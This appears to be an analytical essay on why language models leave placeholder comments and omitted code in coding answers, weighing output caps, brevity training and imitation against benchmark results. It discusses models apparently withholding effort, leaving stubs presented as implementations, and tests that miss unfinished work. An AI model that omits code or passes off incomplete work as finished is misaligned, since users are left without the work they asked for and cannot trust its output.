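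This explanation is harder to apply to GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023. OpenAI has not documented any countdown or stated output budget for that model, and those Anthropic describes came later. Any belief the model had about its limit probably came from training, perhaps from truncated answers or web pages that discussed the 4,096-token cap. No published experiment appears to have tested whether GPT-4 Turbo had such a belief, or whether telling it that it had more room reduced its placeholder comments.

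## Do models leave code out when the full answer would fit?

A model that leaves code out only to avoid truncation should write short answers in full. Paul Gauthier, the developer of Aider, built a benchmark in December 2023 that bears on this, although he meant it to measure and reduce omissions, not explain them. Aider already had a set of 133 small Python exercises. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that GPT-4 Turbo typically left code out of only two or three of them. Those had the most code and involved refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

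Gauthier therefore wrote a program that found 89 larger refactoring jobs in nine popular open-source Python projects. Each job is to move one method (a function that belongs to a class) out of its class and make it a standalone function in the same file. The program picked methods that never use the object they belong to, so the model can copy them almost word for word. If a model leaves out half of such a method, the difficulty of writing it is unlikely to be the reason.

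### How the benchmark detects missing code

Python can turn a program into a syntax tree, whose nodes represent elements of the code such as variables, function calls and assignments. Comments do not appear in the tree. If a model replaces half a method with a placeholder comment, the file may still be valid Python, but the moved function has only about half as many nodes as the original. Each answer has to pass four checks:

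- The edited file is valid Python.
- The method now exists as a separate function outside the class.
- That function has about as many nodes as the original method.
- The class is still in the file and has shrunk by about the same number of nodes.

An answer can fail even if the model left nothing out. The model may misquote the code to be replaced, so that Aider can't apply the edit, or it may copy the method without deleting the original. Passing doesn't prove that the new file works, because the benchmark never runs the code. Gauthier also counted the tasks in which the model added placeholder comments, and this count measures omissions more directly than the score does.

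### How long is a complete answer?

Aider did not publish the lengths of the answers, but we can estimate them from the sizes of the methods. Gauthier looked for methods with 100 to 250 nodes or more. The statement `x = foo(a, b)` has ten nodes and about eight tokens, so ordinary code has roughly one token per node. Comments, indentation and documentation add tokens but few nodes, so if we allow two tokens per node, a method of 250 nodes takes about 500 tokens.

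In both edit formats Gauthier compared, the model has to write the method twice, once to mark it for deletion and once in its new place. The two copies take about 1,000 tokens, a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's output cap. At the same number of tokens per node, only a method with more than 1,000 nodes would reach the 4,096-token cap. A few of the 89 methods may be that large, but most of the answers should have fitted easily. The model would have had to overestimate the length of a typical answer about fourfold to predict truncation, whereas the probes that Merzouk and colleagues trained were off by about a fifth on school mathematics.

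The files were much longer than the answers. About 28 per cent were too large for the 8,000-token (approximate) context window of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If Aider had asked for whole files back, many answers would have exceeded the output limit. Aider's *Editing format* warns that whole-file answers use a lot of tokens and may limit the size of file a model can edit. GPT-4 Turbo may have reacted to the length of its input, even though it had little to write.

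### One model, one output cap, two edit formats

Aider had been asking GPT-4 Turbo for search-and-replace blocks, in which the model quotes the lines to find and then writes their replacements. Gauthier compared these with unified diffs, which mark each line to delete with a minus sign and each line to add with a plus sign, and include the surrounding lines to show where the change belongs.

| Model | Edit format | Tasks completed | Tasks with placeholder comments |
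|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Search-and-replace blocks | 20% | 12 of 89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unified diffs | 61% | 4 of 89 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Search-and-replace blocks | 26% | Not reported |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Unified diffs | 59% | Not reported |

The model's weights and output cap were the same in both GPT-4 Turbo runs, so neither can explain the difference. Output length can't easily explain it either. Both formats require two copies of the method, and a unified diff also adds a mark to every changed line. Aider's instructions for diffs make them longer by encouraging the model to rewrite whole functions instead of changing single lines. If the model tended to keep its output short, it should have left out at least as much code from the diffs, but the number of tasks with placeholder comments fell by two-thirds.

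Gauthier's explanation is that a diff is usually input for a program. The standard tool for applying diffs is rigid and couldn't use a note such as "include original method body", which a person would understand. He thinks asking for a diff makes GPT-4 write as it would for a program and leave fewer informal instructions.

This is plausible, but 12 and 4 are small numbers. If we treat the two runs as independent, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Aider also changed its instructions when it changed the format, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

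Most of the rise in the score must have come from something other than fewer placeholder comments, because GPT-4 Turbo completed about 36 more tasks with unified diffs but wrote such comments in only eight fewer. The other failures with search-and-replace blocks could have been omissions without a comment or edits that Aider couldn't apply. The June 2023 model improved by almost as much, although it came out months before the complaints about laziness. It could not have scored above 72 per cent, because the remaining files didn't fit in its context window.

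Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on whether the edits apply. *Refactoring leaderboard* (Gauthier, 2025) lists the same GPT-4 Turbo model with unified diffs at 50.6 per cent, and only 39.3 per cent of its answers used the format correctly. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, also found a large effect of format when they fine-tuned copies of one 7-billion-weight model to write edits in different formats. The copy trained to return complete code solved 57 per cent of the problems on average, and one trained on unified diffs with line numbers solved 33 per cent. Aider's unified diffs omit the line numbers, which GPT-4 handled badly.

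Gauthier also tested emotional appeals that users had been sharing online. He added a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared truncated code. Scores fell in both formats. This is weak evidence against the idea that GPT-4 Turbo was withholding effort, since the appeals might have helped if it were. But the strange prompt could also have distracted the model from the edit format, and Gauthier does not report how many placeholder comments the model wrote when given the appeals.

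A plain request for more detail had a much larger effect on prose. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, it made one GPT-4o answer about three times as long and one DeepSeek answer more than five times as long, so both models could write longer answers than they did by default.

### Would the Linux translations have fitted?

In *LLMigrate* (March 2025), GPT-4o left code out of 1.67 per cent of translations under 200 lines and 47.4 per cent of those at about 700 lines. Liu and colleagues did not name the version of GPT-4o, so the output cap could have been 4,096 tokens per response (the May 2024 version) or 16,384 (the August 2024 version).

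At 10 tokens a line, 200 lines take about 2,000 tokens, which fits under either cap. A 700-line translation takes about 7,000 tokens, which fits only under the higher cap. If models omit code to avoid truncation, we would therefore expect roughly this increase in omissions from the May version, but not from the August version unless it had learned to omit code under a lower limit.

The results for whole modules fit the truncation-avoidance explanation less well. The table's estimate of the length of a complete translation is based on how much Rust GPT-4o wrote when translating each module one function at a time.

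| Module | Lines of Rust | Estimated tokens | Share of a 4,096-token cap | Share of a 16,384-token cap | Functions with omissions, whole module at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 293 | 2,900 | 72% | 18% | 25% |
| ramfs | 421 | 4,200 | 103% | 26% | 77% |
| math | 535 | 5,400 | 131% | 33% | 32% |

The omissions in *sort* are the clearest problem for truncation avoidance as an explanation, since its lines would have to average 14 tokens for the translation to reach even the lower cap. The ranking of the modules doesn't fit that explanation either, because *math* needs the longest answer, not *ramfs*.

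The estimate for *ramfs* could be much too low, though. The finished module had 5,803 lines of Rust, because a conventional program called BindGen added thousands of lines of definitions from elsewhere in the kernel. If GPT-4o had tried to write those definitions too, it would have needed about 58,000 tokens, more than three times the higher cap. The other two modules needed very few extra lines, so the estimate for *sort* does not have this problem.

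### What else increases with length?

A longer translation contains more places where a model can leave something out. Liu and colleagues counted a whole translation as lazy if it omitted any substantial block, so the rate of lazy translations would rise with length even if the risk of an omission in each function stayed the same.

This effect could be large. The 51 functions in the three modules average about 20 lines each. Suppose that the translations under 200 lines were mostly single functions of this size, and that each had a 1.67 per cent chance of an omission. A 700-line translation would contain about 34 such functions, and the chance of at least one omission would be:

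$$
1-(1-0.0167)^{34}\approx 0.44
$$

That is close to the 47.4 per cent that Liu and colleagues observed. They do not give the typical length of the shorter translations, so the calculation doesn't rule out other changes. But it makes the rise from 1.67 to 47.4 per cent weaker evidence of a length effect than it appears.

The share of functions with omissions is a better measure because it doesn't rise just because there are more functions. This share was also far higher when GPT-4o translated a whole module at once than when it translated one function at a time, in answers averaging perhaps 200 tokens. The extra context and repairs in the function-by-function method probably explain part of the gap, but something about the larger task may also have made omissions more common.

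GPT-4o may have left out more code in modules that were harder to translate. After the function-by-function translation, people had to correct 140 data-type errors in *ramfs*, compared with 13 in *math* and 5 in *sort*. *ramfs* also had the most omissions in whole-module translation, followed by *math* and then *sort*, even though *math* is the longest. But both methods translated the same functions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o left out so much less when it translated them one at a time.

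The length of the prompt may also affect whether models leave code out. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o translate one function at a time, they included only the declarations of the other functions it used, not their full code, hoping that a shorter prompt would reduce the risk of omissions. They did not test the effect of prompt length separately, so the benefit of translating one function at a time could come from the shorter input, the shorter output or both.

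They suggest that omitting code helps a translation pass the Rust compiler. GPT-4o translated the whole modules in a single pass, without seeing any compiler errors. The compiler could therefore have affected those translations only if GPT-4o had learned in training to favor code that compiles, for example from rewards for such code.

### Newer models on files of about 4,000 tokens

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) comes closer to separating length from other causes. It tested 19 models on editing real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from 52 fields, including Python code, accounts and music notation. After each edit, the model had to undo it in a separate session. If a function was dropped during the edit, it would be missing when the model tried to restore the original, which would lower the model's score. The models returned the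 modified files directly, without tools for changing only a few lines.

After 20 such steps, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 per cent on Python. At 10 tokens a line, the documents are 200 to 500 lines long, close to the length at which people complained about GPT-4 Turbo. Most of these newer models could evidently reproduce such files repeatedly with little loss. But the test covers only about six sets of Python documents, and a model could score 98 per cent and still leave out a little code.

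In most other fields, the same models did far worse on documents of similar length. Across all fields, the average model lost about half of the content, and the best three lost about a quarter. Some of that content was corrupted rather than omitted. But the models had the same output caps and similar amounts to write in every field, so length alone cannot explain why they preserved Python better than other documents. Laban and colleagues did find that longer documents made the damage worse.

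Aider also counted placeholder comments in its later tests, which use 225 coding exercises. In results up to May 2025, nearly every model wrote none. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a single comment. The other exceptions were two pairs of models, in which one model planned the change and the other wrote the edit. DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced six comments, and QwQ-32B with a Qwen coding model produced eight, although R1, Claude and QwQ-32B each produced none alone.

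This might support Gauthier's explanation, because a plan for another model is more like advice to a person than input for a program. But Aider does not report whether the comments were in the plans or the edits, and a pair of OpenAI models produced none. Unlike the 89 refactoring tasks, these exercises were also not chosen to provoke models into leaving code out.

If a model omits code to save tokens, it should have some sense of which answer would be shorter. Cheng and colleagues tested this by letting models choose between a diff and the complete code. A diff is shorter for a small change to a long file, but the complete code can be shorter when there are many scattered changes. Advanced models from DeepSeek and OpenAI often chose the longer format, even after seeing examples. Smaller models chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned them on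 the shorter format for each task. Models can therefore learn to choose the shorter format, but ordinary training does not seem to teach them to do it well.

### Placeholders in functions two lines long

The clearest cases of models leaving out code that would easily fit are in very short functions. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) gave open models the first lines of short Python functions, with a description of what each should do, and let them continue the text. Many wrote "# Your code here" where the code should have been. Of 21 models with comparable results, 11 began at least a tenth of their functions with such a comment, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B did so in about 35 per cent. On one problem, the same model wrote a correct two-line solution when software blocked the comment.

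The decision depended mainly on the rest of the file. Zhang and colleagues placed one other function above the unfinished one and varied its contents:

| Function above | Median share of functions left unfinished |
|---|---|
| Finished code | 3% |
| The comment "# Your code here" and an empty body | 98% |
| A line that raises a "not implemented" error | 97% |

The models nearly always copied the exact form of the gap in the function above. Even when there was no function to copy, changing one word in the file path, so that the file looked like a starter file for an exercise instead of a solution, raised the share of unfinished functions by a median of about 17 percentage points.

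Problem difficulty explained less of the variation in placeholder writing than simple features of the prompt did. In three models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, a measure of how well the model could solve each problem explained 8 to 15 per cent of the variation in its tendency to write a placeholder, while four prompt features, such as the length of the description, explained 33 to 47 per cent. The models still tended to leave gaps in problems they found hard. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B left 59 problems unfinished, and after it was shown a finished function, it could solve only 10 of them at least half the time.

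The same thing happened in real files from GitHub. Where the original programmer had written working code, models wrongly left a gap 0.5 per cent of the time, and 7.1 per cent of the time when an earlier function in the file was unfinished. One placeholder comment could therefore lead to more in a long editing session.

However, the effect disappeared when the models answered freely in a chat format, so it can't directly explain the complaints about ChatGPT. It also concerns comments that stand in for unwritten code, not ones that refer to existing code.

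Small models also leave functions unfinished, perhaps more because they lack ability than because they run out of room. *Decalage* (2026) reports that small code models left more than a quarter of their functions as stubs, most of them with empty bodies. Some stubs had comments containing the phrase "in a real implementation" in place of the logic. The functions also used data types that the models had never defined, which suggests poor planning.

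### Which explanations fit?

These omissions don't fit well with the idea that models leave code out only when the full answer would exceed their output cap. GPT-4 Turbo left code out of answers that needed about a quarter of its cap, and GPT-4o left code out of a module that should have fitted under either of its caps. The strongest evidence for the idea is that omissions rose in longer Linux translations, but the model version is unknown, and the rise may partly reflect the greater number of functions.

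A general habit of brevity fits better because it could affect answers of any length, and a length limit in training is one way to produce it. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo wrote fewer placeholder comments in unified diffs, which were no shorter. Imitation does explain this, because people write "rest unchanged" in messages to other people but seldom in a diff, so a model that imitates each kind of text would leave fewer gaps in diffs. Both could also contribute, since a habit of brevity could incline the model to shorten code while the edit format determines whether it uses a placeholder comment to do so.

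Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers that would fit within the output limit. Truncation may have mattered more for files like the 600-line one in the opening example, which was probably too long for GPT-4 Turbo to write in a single response.

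## Did larger output limits reduce placeholder code?

If models leave code out because the full answer won't fit, they should leave out less when services raise the output limit. Output caps on leading models rose from 4,096 tokens in late 2023 to 128,000 or more in late 2026.

| Model | Date | Output cap, in tokens | Lines of code at 10 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 to April 2024 | 4,096 | 410 |
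| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 4,096 | 410 |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | 4,096 | 410 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at release | June 2024 | 4,096 | 410 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same version | July 2024 | 8,192 | 820 |
| GPT-4o, second version | August 2024 | 16,384 | 1,640 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 65,536 | 6,550 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 65,536 | 6,550 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 128,000 | 12,800 |
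| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 128,000 | 12,800 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | Up to 1,048,576, shared with the input | Up to 105,000 |

The figures for GPT-4o and o1-mini come from Lassfolk's copy of Microsoft's table of OpenAI models on Azure. Google Cloud's reference page, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, lists an output limit of 65,536 tokens for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* both list 128,000. Anthropic lists the same limit for four newer models, including the much cheaper Haiku 5.5.

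Google's output limits became harder to state with Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the family's first model on September 30 and presented it as suited to real-world coding. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a Chinese news report on the model's wider release, puts its output limit at 1,048,576 tokens, but the input, reasoning and answer share a window of that size. A 900,000-token prompt would therefore leave fewer than 150,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer. For Gemini 4 Neon, which followed in November, TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* notes that Google's documentation gives both 64,000 and 1 million tokens as the maximum output, without explaining the difference.

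Nearly every increase in the table came with a new model, so if the new model leaves out less code, the reason could be its training rather than the larger cap. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On July 15, 2024, Anthropic doubled the existing model's cap for developers who added a setting to their requests, according to the announcement that Willison (2024) reproduced.

### One model with its limit lifted

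Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* reports that Sonnet regularly wrote so much code that its output cap, then 4,096 tokens, cut it off. Aider's developers got around the cap by changing the tool to collect one answer over several responses.

Aider's *Infinite output* describes how Aider continues an answer that reaches the cap. Aider sends another request with the unfinished answer as the start of the model's reply, the model continues from there, and Aider joins the pieces. It can repeat this as often as necessary, so the cap no longer limits the length of the answer.

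With this change, Sonnet's score on the refactoring benchmark rose from 55.1 to 64.0 per cent (from 49 to 57 of the 89 tasks). The model's weights were the same in both runs. Of the published results, this one comes closest to showing how a larger cap affects a given model's code.

But Aider fixed truncation, which is a different problem from placeholder code. Sonnet had been writing too much for the cap, whereas users complained that GPT-4 Turbo wrote too little. Joining responses can't repair an answer that contains "rest of the method unchanged" and then ends normally before reaching the cap, because there is nothing to continue.

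Some of Sonnet's output was also unnecessary. When a file needed a few small changes far apart, Sonnet often put almost the whole file in a single search-and-replace block. Such a block contains each line twice, so one that covers 200 lines takes about 4,000 tokens, nearly the whole cap, even if only three lines change.

In the same release, Aider also began instructing Sonnet to make smaller edits. Aider doesn't report a separate score for each change, so some of the eight extra tasks may have come from shorter edits that would have fitted under the old cap. The gap is also small. If we treat the two runs as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time.

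The benefit was probably still real, since Aider's developers had seen the cap interrupt Sonnet's work. One early tester reported splitting a JavaScript file into seven smaller files with a single request, which requires the model to output most of the original code again.

Aider reports no such test of GPT-4 Turbo. Its examples of models that can continue an answer in this way come from Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, not OpenAI. OpenAI never raised GPT-4 Turbo's output cap, which its reference page still lists as 4,096 tokens. There is therefore no before-and-after comparison for the model that prompted most of the complaints.

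### Different models under the same cap

Aider's refactoring leaderboard allows a comparison across models. Gauthier last updated it in April 2025, so it contains no model from 2026. These are the results for the models whose caps are known, or whose responses Aider can join:

| Model | Output cap | Edit format | Tasks completed | Tasks in the correct edit format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | None in effect (responses joined) | Search-and-replace | 92.1% | 91.0% |
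| Claude 3 Opus | 4,096 | Search-and-replace | 72.3% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | None in effect (responses joined) | Search-and-replace | 64.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 4,096 | Search-and-replace | 62.9% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 4,096 | Unified diff | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 16,384 | Search-and-replace | 49.4% | 89.9% |
| o1-mini | 65,536 | Search-and-replace | 44.9% | 29.2% |
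| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 4,096 | Unified diff | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 4,096 | Unified diff | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat V2.5 | None in effect (responses joined) | Search-and-replace | 31.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 4,096 | Search-and-replace | 21.4% | 6.8% |

With the same cap of 4,096 output tokens, Claude 3 Opus completed 72.3 per cent of the tasks and the GPT-4 Turbo versions completed between 21.4 and 50.6 per cent. Aider can now get around the cap by joining responses from Opus too, but Opus was already ahead of Sonnet when Aider announced the feature, so the cap probably still applied when Opus was tested.

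A cap of 4,096 tokens was evidently enough for most of these tasks. The gap between Opus and GPT-4 Turbo must come from something other than the cap, such as how the companies trained the two models or how well each model handled the edit format.

Room for longer output did not guarantee a good score either. The output limit for o1-mini was 16 times as high as GPT-4 Turbo's, but o1-mini completed fewer tasks than the November version of GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek Chat V2.5 completed fewer than a third of the tasks, even though Aider can join its responses together.

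### A retrained GPT-4 Turbo with the same cap

When OpenAI released its revised GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024, it wrote that the model "completes tasks like code generation more thoroughly" than the November version. The weights had changed but the output cap stayed at 4,096 tokens, which is the reverse of the Sonnet test.

Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports mixed results that depend on the edit format. With unified diffs, the January model scored lower than the November model (33.7 against 50.6 per cent on the leaderboard). With search-and-replace blocks, the January model did better than the November model, but worse than either model did with unified diffs.

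Aider judged the January model lazier because of its lower scores. Its post doesn't count placeholder comments, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from missing code. The January model used the correct format more often than the November one, so badly formatted edits are unlikely to explain the drop. But Aider tested only edits to existing files, and OpenAI may have reduced omissions in other requests, such as writing a new program in a chat window.

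The next version, from April 2024, scored 34 per cent. Aider called it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo by a significant margin. Yet it solved 62 per cent of Aider's 133 short coding exercises, compared with 63 to 66 per cent for the other GPT-4 models. So a model can get much worse at reproducing long methods while remaining about as good at short problems.

These comparisons are rough. The current leaderboard gives the January and April versions almost equal scores, which doesn't fit the "significant margin" in Aider's post. The November version has scored both 61 and 50.6 per cent with unified diffs, so gaps between models of less than about ten points are weak evidence of a real difference.

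### Two models whose caps rose

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each have an earlier and a later version on the leaderboard, and their scores moved in opposite directions.

OpenAI raised GPT-4o's output cap from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens between the May and August 2024 versions, and its score on Aider's leaderboard fell from 62.9 to 49.4 per cent, or from 56 tasks to 44. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten, so the fall may not be real, but it's hard to find any sign that the larger cap helped. The leaderboard labels the earlier result only "gpt-4o". It must refer to the May version, because Aider was already comparing Sonnet with GPT-4o while Sonnet's cap was 4,096 tokens, before OpenAI released the August version.

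Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 64.0 per cent (57 tasks) for the June version to 92.1 per cent (82 tasks) for the October version. The rise is far too large to be luck, but a larger output limit doesn't explain it, because neither version had to stop at its limit. The June version scored 64.0 per cent after Aider began joining its responses together, and Aider can do the same for the October version.

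### What malformed edits hide

These scores measure omissions only indirectly, because a model can also fail by writing an edit that Aider can't apply. But a malformed edit doesn't always make a model fail the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro used the correct format on only 7.9 per cent of the tasks but completed 49.4 per cent, presumably because it could correct its mistakes on a later attempt. The leaderboard doesn't separate failures by cause, so we can't subtract those caused by bad formatting.

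The August version of GPT-4o used the correct format on 80 tasks but completed only 44, so at least 36 tasks failed even though Aider could read every edit. Those failures must have had a cause other than bad formatting. The May version made formatting mistakes on 41 tasks and failed 33, so bad formatting could explain all of its failures.

The August version thus wrote much cleaner edits but completed fewer tasks. An obvious possible cause is missing code, which Gauthier built the benchmark to provoke. But a model would also fail if it copied the whole method correctly and didn't delete the original.

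For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, better formatting could account for most of the 25 extra tasks that the October version solved. The June version made formatting mistakes on 21 tasks and the October version on 8. Formatting can't account for all 25, because at least 11 of the June version's failures had another cause and the October version failed only 7 tasks in total. DeepSeek Chat V2.5 had at least 32 failures with correctly formatted edits, and no cap was in effect that could have caused them.

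### Placeholder comments on short exercises

The formatting problem doesn't affect Aider's counts of placeholder comments on its 225 short exercises. Of 50 results from December 2024 to May 2025, 47 had no placeholder comments. The other three came from the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two pairs of models already mentioned.

In 15 of the 50 results, the model had to return whole files, the format in which writing "rest of the code unchanged" would save the most output. The placeholder counts for all 15 are still zero.

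The 47 clean results out of 50 may mean that models had largely stopped leaving code out by the end of 2024. GPT-4 Turbo left code out of two or three of the 133 exercises in Aider's older set, or about four in 225. If models still left code out at that rate, each would have less than a 4 per cent chance of completing all 225 exercises without a gap, and 47 clean results out of 50 would be very surprising.

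However, the two sets contain different exercises, and GPT-4 Turbo is not among the 50 results, so it can't be compared with newer models on the same exercises. Its few omissions also occurred in the exercises with the most code. If the newer set has fewer of those, even GPT-4 Turbo might have had no omissions on it.

The results on the 225 short exercises show a floor effect. When a test is too easy to provoke a behaviour, nearly every model scores zero, and the test can't show which models would do it in harder conditions. The August version of GPT-4o wrote no placeholder comments on the exercises, but it failed at least 36 long refactoring tasks for reasons other than formatting, and its exercise results gave no sign of those problems.

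The counts of placeholder comments don't show any effect of the cap either. GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o, all with caps of 16,384 tokens, wrote none. o1-mini, with a cap four times as high, also wrote none. Because the count was already zero at the lower cap, a higher cap couldn't reduce it.

Code with a count of zero could also be incomplete, because the count would miss any part of a solution that GPT-4o mini left out without marking the gap. The model solved only 3.6 per cent of the exercises.

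### Coding agents need less room

By 2026, coding agents had taken over much of the work that people once did by pasting files into a chat window. An agent opens a file, changes a few lines with an editing command and runs the tests. To correct one function in a 600-line file, it may need to write only a few hundred tokens. The rest of the file is already on disk, so the agent doesn't have to fit it into a response and has no reason to write "rest of the code unchanged".

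OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on a wide range of agent tasks. The sample instructions in its 2025 guide to the model call for small changes with a test after each one. They also tell the model to end its turn only when it is sure that it has solved the problem.

OpenAI reports that those instructions, three reminders to persist, use tools and plan, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20 per cent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The weights stayed the same, so a developer can get more finished work out of a model by changing only its instructions. OpenAI does not say how much of the gain came from the reminder to persist, and the score measures how many problems the model solved, not how often it left gaps in the code.

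Agents can also find code they have left out by running tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes how the company's leading public model of November 2026 tests its own work as it goes. If the model leaves out a function that a test calls, the test fails and the model can write the function before it finishes. This helps only with code that the tests run, and the tests in the *FrogNano* training did not check most of what the tasks asked for.

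Current models with the same cap still differ widely in performance. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark for agents, Anthropic reports scores of 32.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 42.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 45.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. All three can write up to 128,000 tokens in a response. As with Opus and GPT-4 Turbo two years earlier, the cap is a poor guide to which model will do better, although these scores depend on many skills besides writing complete code.

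*RealBench* and *Decalage* both still reported unfinished code in 2026, but in new code, where an agent has no existing text to leave in place. Although the move to agents makes "rest unchanged" comments unnecessary, a model can still leave the body of a new function empty.

No published study appears to have counted placeholder comments from one of these agents under a small output cap and a large one.

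### A high cap does not guarantee long answers

A model can stop writing well before it reaches its output limit. In *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that answers ended at around 4,000 tokens, although the service listed a limit of 65,536 for the model. The user had tried two coding tools as well as direct requests.

This is one person's experience, and it has several possible explanations. The tools or the service might have imposed a lower limit without the user's knowledge, or the model might have ended its answers early on its own. The finish reason attached to each response could help distinguish these. The evidence for prose is better, since every model that He, Yang and colleagues tested failed at very long documents.

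Companies also have reasons unrelated to the cap to keep answers short. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it trained the model to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries, so that each task costs customers less. OpenAI was thus still training for brevity in a model whose cap is 31 times as high as GPT-4 Turbo's.

The price of a long answer gives customers the same incentive. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. A 600-line file of 6,000 tokens therefore costs 30 cents with Astra and 18 cents with GPT-4 Turbo. A 200-token edit that makes the same correction costs one cent with Astra. The full file costs 30 times as much as the edit at any per-token price, though with Claude Haiku 5.5, at its lowest price of $0.50 per million output tokens, the file costs only 0.3 cents.

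A model can use fewer tokens without leaving out code. OpenAI reports that Astra scored a record 74 per cent on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, while using fewer steps and tokens than other leading models. It could have saved those tokens on reasoning, repeated attempts or unnecessary rewriting. But if GPT-4 Turbo generally gave short answers because its training favoured them, raising the output limit would not have removed that tendency.

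### What larger caps can take credit for

Larger caps most clearly reduced truncation. At 10 tokens a line, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor the first version of GPT-4o could return the 600-line file in one response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could from July 2024, once a developer switched on the higher limit. The same file uses less than 5 per cent of the cap on Claude Fable 5. A model that already tended to write the whole file can now finish it, as Sonnet did once Aider joined its responses together.

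Larger output limits could have reduced placeholder code between 2024 and 2026, but any effect would have to come mostly through training. A company has little reason to train a model on answers of 10,000 tokens if its service will cut them off at 4,096. Raising the cap makes it worthwhile to use longer examples and higher length limits in training. In the Skywork experiment, answers grew longer soon after the training limit rose.

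Published results can't confirm that larger output limits reduced placeholder code, because the companies made other changes over the same period. They trained models to work as agents, gave them tools for editing files in small pieces, and relied more on tests to score their code. Each of these changes could reduce omissions without a larger output limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training length limits for the models on Aider's leaderboard, so outsiders can't tell whether those limits rose along with the output limits. If the training limit did rise for the August version of GPT-4o, the increase was not enough to raise the model's refactoring score.
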